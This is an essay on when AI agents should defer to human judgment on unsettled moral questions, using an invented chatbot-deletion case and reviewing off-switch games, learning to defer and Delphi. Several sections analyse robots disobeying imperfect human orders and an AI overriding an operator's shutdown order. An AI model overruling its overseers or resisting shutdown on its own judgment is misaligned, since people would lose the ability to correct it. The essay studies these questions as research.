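# Deferring to human judgment on questions humans have never settled

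## What deference is and what makes a question unsettled

Some researchers want AI systems to defer to humans, which means handing certain decisions to people and acting on their judgment even when the system's own assessment differs. The usual reason for deferring is that people have something the system lacks, such as knowledge of what they want or of what their community allows. This may not hold, particularly when new technology creates choices for which no community has yet worked out a norm, meaning a shared expectation about what people may, must or must not do in a kind of situation. What a system gains by asking about such a choice depends on how people arrive at an answer, how the system puts the question, and whom it asks.

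The following case is invented. After his mother died, a man built a chatbot from the messages she had sent him. Some months later, he tells the AI agent that manages his files to delete the chatbot. The chatbot has asked to keep running, and his sister, who talks to it most evenings, objects to deleting it. The mother left no instructions and, as far as anyone knows, never thought about the matter. The agent has the access it needs to delete the chatbot in under a second.

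Several familiar norms might apply. Owners may delete their software. Heirs may burn old letters, although many families would expect them to ask a sibling first. Nobody may end a person's life for convenience when that person begs to go on living. Any of these norms would settle the question if the agent knew that it applied, but which one applies depends on what the chatbot is, and no community has an accepted way of deciding that.

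### Learned norm models and Delphi

Programmers could try to write norms down as rules, or they could have a model learn them from examples. Developers train a learned norm model on human judgments of everyday situations, then use it to steer or limit what an AI does. *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) proposed such a model as a prior, a bias toward some actions that an agent has before it learns its task. Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, gave agents in text-based games two rewards, one for task performance and one from a model that classifies text as normative or non-normative. Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, restricted their agent to actions that fitted the social knowledge in a specially trained language model.

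Delphi was the model that drew the most public attention. The Allen Institute for AI released it with an online demo on 14 October 2021, and *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) recounts that social media users began posting its answers almost immediately. To build it, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues took a language model already trained on common-sense questions and trained it further on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments, which they call the Norm Bank (*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, 2025). A user types in a situation, and Delphi returns a class (positive, negative or discretionary) with a short phrase. It labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. The idea goes back to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to put many cases to many people and look for the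 pattern in their judgments.

The method worked on familiar things, including new combinations of them. On examples held back from training, Delphi's output matched the annotators' labels 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% to 79.5% for the general-purpose language models of the time. Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 situations with added context of varying complexity. Whenever the context shifted people's judgment of a simpler case, Delphi's prediction shifted in the same direction.

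The chatbot case is new in a different way. The situations in the Norm Bank come mostly from posts on two Reddit forums, letters to an advice column and very short stories. A smaller source, with about 21,000 of the 1.7 million judgments, deliberately excluded divisive matters such as mercy killing and capital punishment (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*). Those are arguably the human questions closest to whether to end something that asks to go on. The annotators were mainly educated white Americans. Talat and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, object that Delphi can only approximate the moral judgments of the population it was trained on, and that population has no common judgment about the chatbot. The 92.8% figure measures agreement with existing labels, so it doesn't show how well Delphi would handle the chatbot case.

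Delphi would still return an answer. Its "discretionary" class means that the choice is up to the individual, which is itself a fairly definite norm. It has no class for questions that nobody has settled, so a son who received "discretionary" would reasonably take it as permission. Near the edge of the training data, the answers also depend on trivial details. Practising drums was "okay" at 12:15 but "rude" at 12:30. Torturing a cat in secret was "cruel", but "okay" if others don't see it. Performing genocide was "okay" if it creates jobs. An agent that relied on such a model might well get one verdict if it described an act as deleting an old program and another if it described the same act as deleting a mother's voice, with no indication of which description to use.

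Delphi is an old system, and a current model is unlikely to make its mistake about the drums. But greater capability fixes that kind of error and does not supply a norm that no community holds. Delphi's developers never offered it as an authority. They were modelling people's judgments, and they write that it is not ready to guide anyone's day-to-day ethical decisions.

If the model is a stand-in for people's judgments, the natural thing to do when it fails is to ask the people. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher who works at Anthropic, makes the same suggestion about philosophical questions generally. He thinks AI systems that are safe but unsure could in many cases "just ask us". This would work for the genocide query, because the gap was in the model and anyone the system asked would correct it. In the chatbot case the gap is in the norms,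 so the son has no settled norm to go by either.

### Deference and consulting

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, describes deference as an AI system actively leaving certain decisions to humans, possibly even when the system believes it understands better what is right or what they will later prefer. It gives the example of a doctor, Betty, who is confident that her bed-ridden patient Allan should have an anesthetic to help him sleep. The law requires her to ask him, and she expects him to refuse. She must leave the decision to him, even though she is sure he will get it wrong, and not slip the drug in with his other medicines.

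Deference means acting on a person's or group's judgment because it is theirs, even where one's own judgment differs. Consulting, a milder practice that is often also called deference, means weighing a human answer with other evidence, without being bound by it. If Betty had asked Allan how he usually sleeps and then made up her own mind, she would have consulted him.

A small calculation shows where the two come apart. Let *q* be the agent's credence that deletion is right, which is simply its own probability for that, and let *r* be the son's reliability, the probability that his answer is correct whichever way the truth lies. Suppose *q* is 0.3 and *r* is 0.6, and he says "delete". By Bayes' rule the agent's credence becomes

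0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 0.39.

An agent that consults, and then takes whichever option is likelier to be right, keeps the chatbot. An agent that defers deletes it. With *r* at 0.8 the credence would have risen to about 0.63 and both agents would delete. In general the consulting agent goes along with a "delete" only if *r* is greater than 1 − *q*, here 0.7, whereas the deferring agent goes along regardless. (Whether asking is worth the trouble in the first place depends on the costs of error and delay as well.)

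Deference also needs somebody to defer to. Betty has a law that names the patient as that person, but the agent has an order from the son, an objection from the sister, and no norm that ranks them. The choice of whom to defer to can matter a great deal. *ARCHES* gives the example of an AI system running a city's electrical grid that defers to a single human on whether to shut it down, and many people could suffer or die as a result.

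Suppose the agent asks the son. He may never have met or heard of a case like this, so he has no norm to apply and makes up an answer. Or he may have a strong intuition, a judgment that comes quickly and without conscious reasoning, but one that is unreliable here because it developed from other cases. The chatbot writes as his mother wrote, so he may transfer his feelings about her to it, whether or not it warrants them. Or the agent's wording may decide his answer. "Shall I remove the program that imitates your mother?" and "Shall I end it, although it has asked to go on?" describe the same act, but he could sincerely say yes to one and no to the other. Psychologists call this a framing effect: a change in judgment that comes from wording, order or the choice of options while the facts stay the same.

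Carlsmith describes this last failure when he discusses how a very capable AI could find out what people count as manipulation. The system might foresee that presenting the matter one way would get answer A and presenting it another way would get answer B, so asking already raises the question of what counts as manipulation. He adds that the case may be too complicated for people to follow, or there may be no time. Neither obstacle applies in the chatbot case, where the son can understand everything and has all week, but his answer could still be of little use.

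### Unknown answers, missing answers and opposed answers

A question about what to do is unsettled if no community has an accepted norm for it or an accepted way to derive one. Some unsettled questions have a correct answer that nobody knows. Suppose everyone agreed that the agent should keep the chatbot if and only if the chatbot can suffer. Whether it can suffer is presumably a matter of fact, so whether the agent should keep it would be too, even if no test for suffering exists.

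Other unsettled questions are indeterminate, meaning they have no correct answer until someone decides them. Suppose now that everyone knows the chatbot feels nothing. The son still wants to get rid of it, and the sister still wants to keep it. Someone still has to decide whether a talking likeness of a dead woman passes to her heirs like furniture or calls for some of the respect they would owe her body. Quite possibly, no further fact would answer that question.

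For an indeterminate question, the quantity *r* has no meaning. The son's answer is only a decision, which his sister may or may not accept, and it is neither correct nor incorrect when he gives it. If a correct answer exists and is merely unknown, the agent can look for better-informed people or wait for evidence. It is often hard to tell the two kinds of question apart, partly because people dispute whether moral principles are objectively true or express human needs in a time and place. Jiang and colleagues call this dispute millennia old and do not expect to see it resolved.

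Communities can disagree about a question that each of them has settled. Delphi returned "it's normal" for eating with the left hand in India, where people consider it unclean and offensive. Indians have one norm and the American annotators have another, and a system that asked a person in Delhi would get a dependable answer. Capital punishment is harder because people with firm and opposed norms live under one law, but there too the problem is a conflict between existing norms. If the son's religion forbade speaking images of the dead and the sister's cherished them, the agent would have to choose between the two norms or find terms both siblings could accept, and more reflection by either sibling would probably not help.

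### Armstrong's morally underdefined situations

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong has put together the fullest collection of unsettled questions in this literature. His *Beyond the human training distribution* borrows a term from machine learning. A model's training distribution is the range of cases it learned from, and Armstrong says humans have one too, made up of the real and imagined situations about which they have at least vague preferences. His example of a case outside it is an AI chief executive whose company makes semi-sentient teddy bears, grown in part from cloned human brain tissue, as companions and assistants. The government bans further production and the company closes. The shareholders now own the only bears in existence, which gives them status and very good listeners, as the AI had planned. Armstrong is uneasy about the brain tissue, but he notes that people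 already keep less sentient beings as pets and says he could decide either way.

Armstrong later called such situations morally underdefined rather than undefined, since he thinks people can still deal with them. They draw analogies and extend their values, mostly without disaster, but he concedes that the result may depend on which analogy comes to mind first and how they heard of the case. He offers this as an observation and reports no experiment.

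Many of his cases concern whole brain emulations, which are computer copies of human minds. Perfect copies might end death, but imperfect ones raise questions nobody has had to answer. Would people accept losing a year's memories if they could still view them as stored images and video? Would they accept a radically changed personality, or a subtly manipulated one? These cases mix the unknown and the indeterminate. What the copying would lose is at least partly a factual question, but people may have to decide how much someone can lose and still be worth calling the same person.

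Armstrong's favourite example needs no new technology. When the southern states left the Union before the American Civil War, the constitution seemed to rule out secession, but people had never had to decide whether it empowered a president to prevent it. There were precedents, decided cases that later decisions are expected to follow or distinguish, but they could be extended in several directions. James Buchanan held that secession was illegal and that the federal government could do nothing to stop it. His successor, Abraham Lincoln, claimed war powers and stopped it. On Armstrong's account, no adviser could have looked up the right answer for either president. A constitutional lawyer might reply that the text implied an answer all along. That would make the question unknown rather than indeterminate, but it would have been of little practical use in 1861.

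Armstrong worries most about underdefined situations where the stakes are high. In most of his examples, a wrong choice would do limited harm. But some situations involve both a huge potential good and a huge potential bad, and a wrong decision there could be extremely harmful. He cites the repugnant conclusion, a result in population ethics that says a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, happier one. It would be terrible to create such a world and only then discover an argument against the theory that recommended it.

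Carlsmith observes that as it becomes less clear whether a concept covers a case, the question often matters less too, either because it has no answer or because the features that make the case borderline also make it less important. Someone who values life and comes across a self-replicating cellular automaton, a pattern on a grid that copies itself by simple rules, need not worry much about whether it is alive. Even if it is, it has less of whatever made life valuable in ordinary cases. He adds that people get philosophical questions wrong all the time without catastrophe. The mistakes can do serious harm, but they are existential only if they set civilization on a wrong path more or less permanently. He believes mistakes on some questions about AI manipulation and about decisions that later generations cannot revise would do that.

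His argument seems right about the automaton, but it assumes that less is at stake when a concept applies less clearly. That assumption fails in Armstrong's more serious cases. The people who would submit to an imperfect emulation are undoubtedly persons, and they could lose everything. The constitutional status of secession was unclear, but that did not make the war any smaller. The argument also fits indeterminate questions better than unknown ones, because being unsure whether something has a full inner life is different from knowing that it has a faint one.

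The chatbot could be either. If it is only a little like a person, deleting it involves only a little of what makes killing a person wrong, and the sister's grief probably matters most. If nobody can tell whether it has experiences, the possible loss is much greater, but its probability is unknown. The son can still delete the chatbot next week, but if the agent erases the only copy today, neither he nor his sister can get it back.

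## When asking a person beats acting or holding back

The agent in the chatbot case can delete the chatbot, leave it alone, or ask the son to confirm and do what he says. A small model shows when asking is best. Suppose deleting is worth +1 if right and −1 if wrong, and leaving the chatbot alone is worth 0. As before, *q* is the agent's credence that deletion is right and *r* is the son's reliability.

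An agent that acts on its own credence gains 1 with probability *q* and loses 1 with probability 1 − *q*, so acting is worth

*q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1.

If the agent obeys the son, it deletes the chatbot only when he says yes. He says yes correctly with probability *qr* and mistakenly with probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*). When he says no, the chatbot stays and the outcome is worth 0. Obeying is therefore worth

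*qr* − (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*) = *q* + *r* − 1.

Obeying beats acting when *q* + *r* − 1 is greater than 2*q* − 1, which simplifies to *r* > *q*. It beats holding back when *q* + *r* − 1 is greater than 0, which means *r* > 1 − *q*. Both conditions have to hold, so an agent that is 70% sure that acting is right, or 70% sure that it is wrong, needs a person who is right more than 70% of the time.

| *q* | *r* | Delete at once | Leave alone | Obey the son | Best choice |
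|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | obey |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | delete or obey |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | delete |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | all equal |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | delete or leave alone |

In the first three rows, the son prevents some wrong deletions but also blocks some right ones. At *r* = 0.9, he prevents a wrong deletion in 27 cases out of 100 and blocks a right one in 7. At *r* = 0.7, both figures are 21, so asking gains nothing. At *r* = 0.6, he blocks 28 right deletions and prevents only 18 wrong ones.

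A person who guesses has an *r* of 0.5. Obeying him is worth *q* − 0.5, the same as obeying a coin toss. That is halfway between the values of acting and holding back, so it can never beat the better of the two. Someone who is systematically misled, perhaps because the chatbot's voice leads most sons to the wrong answer, has an *r* below 0.5, and obeying him is worse than obeying a coin toss. The harm comes from having to obey him, since an agent that knew his *r* was 0.4 could consult him and treat his "yes" as slight evidence for "no".

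If an agent's *q* and *r* are both correct, it never does worse by consulting than by obeying. When *r* exceeds both thresholds, consulting and obeying lead to the same action. Any argument for strict deference therefore has to rest on errors in *q* or *r*, or on something other than getting the right answer.

### The off-switch game

Researchers first developed this kind of model for a different problem, whether an AI would let a person switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can take an action, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait for a human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure how much the action is worth to her.

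A rational human lets the action through only if it is good for her, so waiting keeps the good outcomes and discards the bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for such a human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. In the model above, this human has an *r* of 1, so waiting is worth *q*, and a robot that is 70% sure the action is good gains 0.3 by waiting.

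Deferring helps here because the human knows what she wants and the robot doesn't. The advantage disappears if she decides at random, and it can disappear if she decides badly about something the robot is sure of. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

For people between these extremes, they used a "noisily rational" human. The probability that she allows an action worth *U* to her is

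1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β)),

where a larger β means more noise. With values of +1 and −1, each β corresponds to a fixed *r* between 0.5 and 1. The formula has two features that suit familiar choices better than unsettled ones. It never puts *r* below 0.5, which excludes the son misled by his mother's voice. It also makes mistakes rarer as the stakes rise, since a large *U* swamps the noise. That seems reasonable for someone choosing between a good hotel and a terrible one, but nothing suggests that people judge imperfect brain emulations more accurately because more depends on it. A more general theorem in the same paper does cover misled people: waiting can be best only if, on average, the human becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises.

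The game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files. The human knows whether she runs the old or the new version of her operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth +3 on the old system and −1 on the new one, where it fails harmlessly. New code is worth +5 on the new system and −5 on the old one, which it crashes. If the assistant always asks, her best policy is to approve only when she has the new system, and the average payoff is 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. Always asking does worse because she can't tell when the code is the old kind, which can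 do little damage.

"The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game" proves that an AI can always defer to a rational human who knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. If one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely decide alone. When each knows something the other doesn't and can't fully share it, giving the human more information sometimes makes the AI's best policy less deferential.

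In the chatbot case, sharing information would help up to a point. The agent may have read every conversation the sister has had with the chatbot, and the son knew his mother. But neither has observed whether the chatbot can suffer, so they could tell each other everything they know and still both be wrong.

### Obeying someone who makes mistakes

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, calculated how much value is lost when a robot obeys an imperfectly rational person over many decisions. At each step the person orders an action, and the robot chooses whether to carry it out. She knows what she values but sometimes orders the wrong action. They compared a robot that always obeys with one that uses all her orders so far to estimate her values, then takes the action that is best according to that estimate.

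With a correct model of the human, the best robot of the second kind never does worse on average than the obedient one, and the two behave identically only if the human is perfectly rational. The robot gains its advantage only by disobeying, and in the long run it follows an order only when the ordered action is best anyway. It can gain more when the human is less rational, but it also learns more slowly because her orders are noisier. Consulting has the same advantage over obeying, except that here the robot learns from a long series of orders.

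Milli and colleagues examined two ways a robot's model of a human could be wrong. The first is misjudging how rational she is. This error doesn't affect a robot that picks the values under which her orders would be most probable, but it can mislead a robot that also starts from prior beliefs about her values.

A robot's mistakes about what a person cares about matter more. In simulations, a robot whose model included irrelevant considerations obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model left out something the person cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed.

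The case in their paper closest to an unsettled question is one where the robot's model lacks a relevant consideration. Suppose the agent's model of the son covers storage costs, privacy and his sister's feelings, but not the idea that someone could wrong a likeness of the dead. The agent might overrule him with unjustified confidence. As a safeguard, they propose a trial period in which the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks how often its own estimate, made from a single order, would have led it to follow that order. If the estimate and the order often disagree, the robot's model probably lacks something, and it keeps obeying. This worked well in simulation, but it requires a series of orders, and the son faces this decision only once.

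The result is also hard to apply here because the simulated human always knows what she values and errs only in giving orders that don't match those values. A son who has never formed a view about likenesses of the dead may have no such values for his orders to reveal. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience while their models of people are unreliable. That advice seems right when the person knows something the robot has missed, but it is weaker when both have missed it.

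### Measuring reliability from past cases

In some settings developers can estimate *r* directly. "Learning to defer" methods train a program both to answer cases and to choose which ones to pass to an expert. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) introduced one that later work builds on. It uses past cases, each with the correct answer and the expert's answer. Training rewards the program for answering correctly and, on cases where the expert was correct, for deferring. The program thus learns what sorts of case the expert gets right, even if she relies on information the program lacks.

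The ideal program defers when the expert's chance of being correct on a case is at least as high as the probability the program gives its own best answer. With two possible answers, that probability is the larger of *q* and 1 − *q*, so the rule is the same as the condition derived above, except in ties.

Even on familiar tasks, a person's reliability changes. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks an expert's recent accuracy and defers to her less when it drops. In experiments with simulated experts, the system outperformed methods that treat *r* as fixed.

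None of this works without correct answers to learn from. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) describes learning to defer as starting from a dataset of inputs, ground-truth labels and expert predictions. A biopsy can eventually supply the label for a mammogram. In the chatbot case, the agent lacks past cases, and more cases alone wouldn't help. If ten thousand sons had already deleted such chatbots, their choices would show how sons tend to answer, but nobody could say which of them had answered correctly.

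The agent might borrow an estimate from a similar question, such as how well people judge when to put down a sick pet. But to choose a similar question, it would have to decide whether the chatbot is more like a pet, a person or a box of letters, which is the original dispute. It may only be able to estimate a wide range. The value of obeying rises linearly with *r*, so only the average of that range matters for a single decision. If every value of *r* between 0.4 and 0.9 is equally likely, the agent can use 0.65. An agent with a *q* of 0.5 should then obey, which is worth 0.15, while the alternatives are worth 0. With a *q* of 0.7 it should act without asking, since acting is worth 0.4 and obeying 0.35.

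### When the agent's own credence is wrong

The calculations so far assume that the agent's *q* is calibrated, meaning that things to which it gives a probability of 70% turn out to be true 70% of the time. Suppose it gives 95% to a class of actions that are right only 60% of the time, and that it could ask someone with an *r* of 0.7. The agent calculates that acting is worth 0.9 and obeying 0.65, so it acts, but the true values are 0.2 and 0.3. An overconfident agent therefore fails to defer in some cases where deferring would help.

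Some evidence suggests that this is a practical problem. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, reports tests of 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The chat-tuned models were poorly calibrated, and the more capable ones were no better calibrated. Still, they were right more often when they gave their top answer a higher probability, and this link was stronger in more capable models. The tests used questions with known answers, and newer models may do better.

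Unfamiliar situations are harder because the agent may not recognise them as unfamiliar. Plaut describes a video game in which an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent jumped over it and continued to the right-hand wall. It had learned to go right, which in training had always led to the coin. Plaut and his collaborators then let the agent ask for help. Several sophisticated methods of detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking at random.

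This is a good reason to distrust *q* in new situations, but not a reason to trust *r*. Checking either number requires known correct answers, and unsettled questions don't have any. There is still a modest argument for asking a person, which is that copies of one model will tend to make the same mistake in every household, while sons may make different ones, unless their answers only reflect how the AI phrased the question.

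Developers could also make the agent less sure of itself, but that can make it less useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful to the person it served when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding uncertainty beyond that point made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell faster when it had more actions to choose from.

Deferring can also be disastrous, as in the example from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* of a power grid left to one operator. Suppose that shutting down is right 1% of the time the question arises, and that the operator judges correctly 95% of the time. If a needed shutdown counts as 1 and a needless one as −1, obeying the operator is worth 0.01 + 0.95 − 1 = −0.04 on average, so the system should keep the power on. Only about one in six of the operator's shutdown orders would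 be right, because emergencies are so rare that mistaken orders outnumber correct ones. These values understate the harm of a needless blackout if hospitals lose power. Adding more operators and taking a majority vote would help only if they didn't all make the same errors.

But the 1% is the system's own figure. If the system is malfunctioning, that figure may be wrong, and the operator's order may be the only remedy. The example is a reason not to let one person black out a city with an order, but it doesn't show that the system should make the final decision. *ARCHES* itself calls for experiments on how to balance deference and autonomy, with the aim of reducing rare but severe failures from badly specified systems.

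One possible compromise is to obey every order to stop and to treat an order to go ahead as evidence. That would work reasonably well for the son and his sister, because an unnecessary stop leaves the chatbot intact, but not for the grid, where stopping is the dangerous action.

### Caution, delay and reversible action

Plaut's agenda centers on caution. His example is a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty counter and now finds a vase in the way. Its training doesn't show whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. He argues that the robot should ask for help or fall back on something known to be safe, such as doing nothing. The vase's owner can settle the matter at once, but the son may not be able to settle his own question, so the fallback matters more in his case.

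Fairly simple instructions can make current systems more cautious. Plaut and his colleagues tested 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks involving software tools, and told them in detail when to quit. A model acting as judge scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Average safety rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Plaut points out that the experiment can't separate the effect of quitting from that of a general reminder about safety, and he planned a further comparison to separate them.

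Caution matters most when a mistake is permanent. Suppose wrongly erasing the only copy of the chatbot has a value of −10 instead of −1. With *q* at 0.7, deleting without asking is now worth −2.3, and obeying the son is better than leaving the chatbot alone only if he is right more than 81% of the time. The agent should usually refrain, even though it still leans toward deletion.

An agent that can ask for help can still make permanent mistakes. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved that, in general, a learning algorithm must either query a mentor constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. The algorithm can avoid both outcomes if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) takes the same approach, with an agent that acts alone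 in familiar states and asks for help in others. This agent is guaranteed to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor would, but if the mentor is guessing, the agent is relying on those guesses.

Often a reversible action is better than either a permanent one or none. The agent could suspend the chatbot and store a copy that neither sibling can run. Say this is worth 0.8 if getting rid of the chatbot is right, since the son gets most of what he wants, and −0.2 if it is wrong, since the sister loses some evenings. Storing the copy is then worth

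0.8*q* − 0.2(1 − *q*) = *q* − 0.2.

If a wrong deletion again counts as a loss of 1, obeying the son beats the reversible option only if *r* is above 0.8, whatever *q* is. The figures are invented, but they show that a human answer must be more reliable to be worth following when there is an easily reversible option. That option also gives the son a few weeks to think, although this may not make him any more reliable.

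Holding back can do harm that the model's value of 0 leaves out. *ARCHES* notes that an AI system that stops controlling a car or an aircraft may put people in danger, and suggests that a safe shutdown should leave things in a state where a human can take over. Waiting for a reply can also cause problems. Electric Elves, which arranged meetings for a group of researchers at the University of Southern California for six months, weighed the likely quality of each party's decision against the chance of getting a reply and the disruption a delay would cause. That trade-off is manageable for a meeting because everyone knows roughly how disruptive a delay would be.

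An agent that always holds back also learns nothing about what it declined to do. It would be of little use when new technology keeps raising new questions, and the son might switch to a less scrupulous program that deletes the chatbot at once. Inaction also gives the sister what she wants, so it isn't neutral between the siblings. Duffey (2026) argues in *Admissibility Alignment* that any rule for blocking harmful actions must trade false alarms against the risk of catastrophe, and that choosing the trade-off is a value judgment. A developer who sets a cautious default has therefore already decided part of the question the agent was going to ask.

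All of these calculations assume that deleting the chatbot is either right or wrong. If the question is indeterminate, there is no fact for the agent's credence to be about, so *q* and *r* are undefined and the values +1 and −1 don't apply. The agent may not notice, since it could report a *q* of 0.5 either because the evidence about the chatbot's experiences is evenly balanced or because no evidence could bear on the question, and the arithmetic would be the same.

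## How people answer when they have no norm to apply

If the agent asks the son whether to delete the chatbot, he will almost certainly give an answer. He may compare the chatbot to something he already knows how to treat, or think about why people have rules against killing and against burning a relative's keepsakes. He may also form a view only because he was asked. He could do all of this in half a minute without noticing, but each way of reaching an answer has its own weaknesses.

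### Analogies and the purposes of rules

People who reason by analogy apply their verdict on a familiar case to a new one that resembles it. If the chatbot is like a box of letters, the son can delete it once he has spoken to his sister. If it is more like his mother's old dog, he can't delete it just because he finds it upsetting. A careful person then looks for differences that would spoil the comparison. For instance, the chatbot can ask to be kept, unlike the letters, and the son can store a copy of it, unlike the dog.

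In familiar cases, people have norms for which differences to ignore. They know, for example, that stealing a red car is as bad as stealing a blue one. They have no such norm for whether a chatbot's request to keep running matters, which is most of what the son has to decide. He and his sister could both reason carefully from different comparisons and reach opposite verdicts.

People can also ask what a rule is for. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied how people find exceptions to the well-established norm against cutting in line. A deli customer can usually go straight to the counter for a refill of tap water, but usually not for another soda, even if the soda takes no longer to serve.

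In one study, online participants read short scenarios about cutting in line at a deli, an airport or a bathroom, 25 in all, and answered yes or no to whether it was acceptable. The analysis used answers from the 301 participants who passed an attention check. The researchers also recorded whether the person cutting in wanted the line's main service, such as buying something at the deli or going through airport security. A rule that lets people through if they want anything else is fairly close to reasoning from the line's purpose, but it wasn't enough to explain the answers. It predicts a clean split between allowed and forbidden, whereas approval varied by degrees from one scenario to the next.

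Participants also rated how much better or worse off the cutter and the people waiting would be, and what would happen if everyone in that situation cut in. The last rating tracked the verdicts most closely. Awad and colleagues call this way of thinking universalization. If everyone in that situation could cut in and things would still go well, people could presumably agree to allow it. The evidence is a correlation, so some participants may have decided first and rated the consequences to match. Half the participants gave the ratings before the verdicts and half afterwards, and the order made no detectable difference in any scenario.

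People can apply universalization to a deli line because everyone knows what the line is for and roughly how bad a five-minute wait is. Unless the son knows whether such chatbots would lose anything by being deleted, he can't answer what would happen if everyone deleted them.

He would have similar trouble identifying the purpose of the norm against killing, which might be to protect beings that want to go on living, beings that can suffer, or the peace of the community. For ordinary people, all three purposes lead to the same answer, so nobody has had to choose between them. The son would have to choose, because the chatbot says it wants to go on living, but it may be unable to suffer.

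### Preferences that form during the question

The son may have no preference for the agent to discover. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes the view, which emerged from two decades of research on decisions, that people often construct a preference as they answer instead of reporting one they already had. Part of the evidence is that people can rank the same options in opposite orders when asked in two ways that should be equivalent.

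The classic demonstration is an experiment with gambles that Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1971. One gamble offered a good chance of a modest prize and the other a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer gamble but set a higher price on the riskier one. A person with a fixed ranking would not do this. Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist at all if people's rankings depend on how they are asked.

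The same can happen with moral judgments. *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, reports six studies with 719 people on sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by sacrificing others. People's judgments of which of two actions was more moral could reverse depending on the task they were given and how the actions were presented.

Constructed preferences may also be short-lived. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they made a decision, but had returned to baseline a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. One explanation is that the mind temporarily adjusts how much each consideration seems to matter until they all favour the same option, which makes choosing easier.

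On this account, the son might decide to delete the chatbot and sincerely feel, for fifteen minutes, that his mother would have hated it and that his sister's evenings with it are unhealthy. That doesn't make his decision worthless, since he has to decide somehow. But if an agent recorded these feelings as his lasting values and used them a year later to decide what to do with a chatbot of his father, it could be relying on a preference he no longer has.

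### How often people change their answers

If people construct their answers, they may answer the same case differently on different occasions. Response instability is how often a person does this. The most detailed evidence on it concerns which of two patients should get the only available kidney, a choice hospitals face.

For *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues recruited 1,410 members of the public for five online sessions, with up to three days between them. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of imaginary patients and chose which patient in each pair should get a kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including the years of life a transplant would add, time on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past drinking and past violent crimes. Many people dropped out, and the results cover the 404 who completed at least three sessions and passed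 the attention checks.

Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. To keep participants from recognising them, the researchers shuffled the order of the facts and swapped the patients between left and right. In the two easiest pairs, seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the two hardest, four favoured each. For each person and pair, the researchers found which patient the person chose more often and calculated the share of choices that went to the other patient. On average this share ranged from 6% to 20%, and it was higher for pairs that were harder for the person judging them.

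A score of 20% on this measure is more than halfway to choosing at random. Participants saw each repeated pair between six and ten times, so someone who tossed a coin every time would still favour one patient by luck, and would score between 34% and 38% on average.

Instability also limits reliability. If a question has one correct answer and the son gives one answer 80% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise, his *r* on that question is 0.8 if his usual answer is correct and 0.2 if it is wrong. When the agent could store a copy of the chatbot, with the payoffs assumed earlier, obeying the son was better only if his *r* was above 0.8. The *r* of a son as unstable as the average participant on the hardest pairs couldn't be above 0.8 even if his usual answer were always right.

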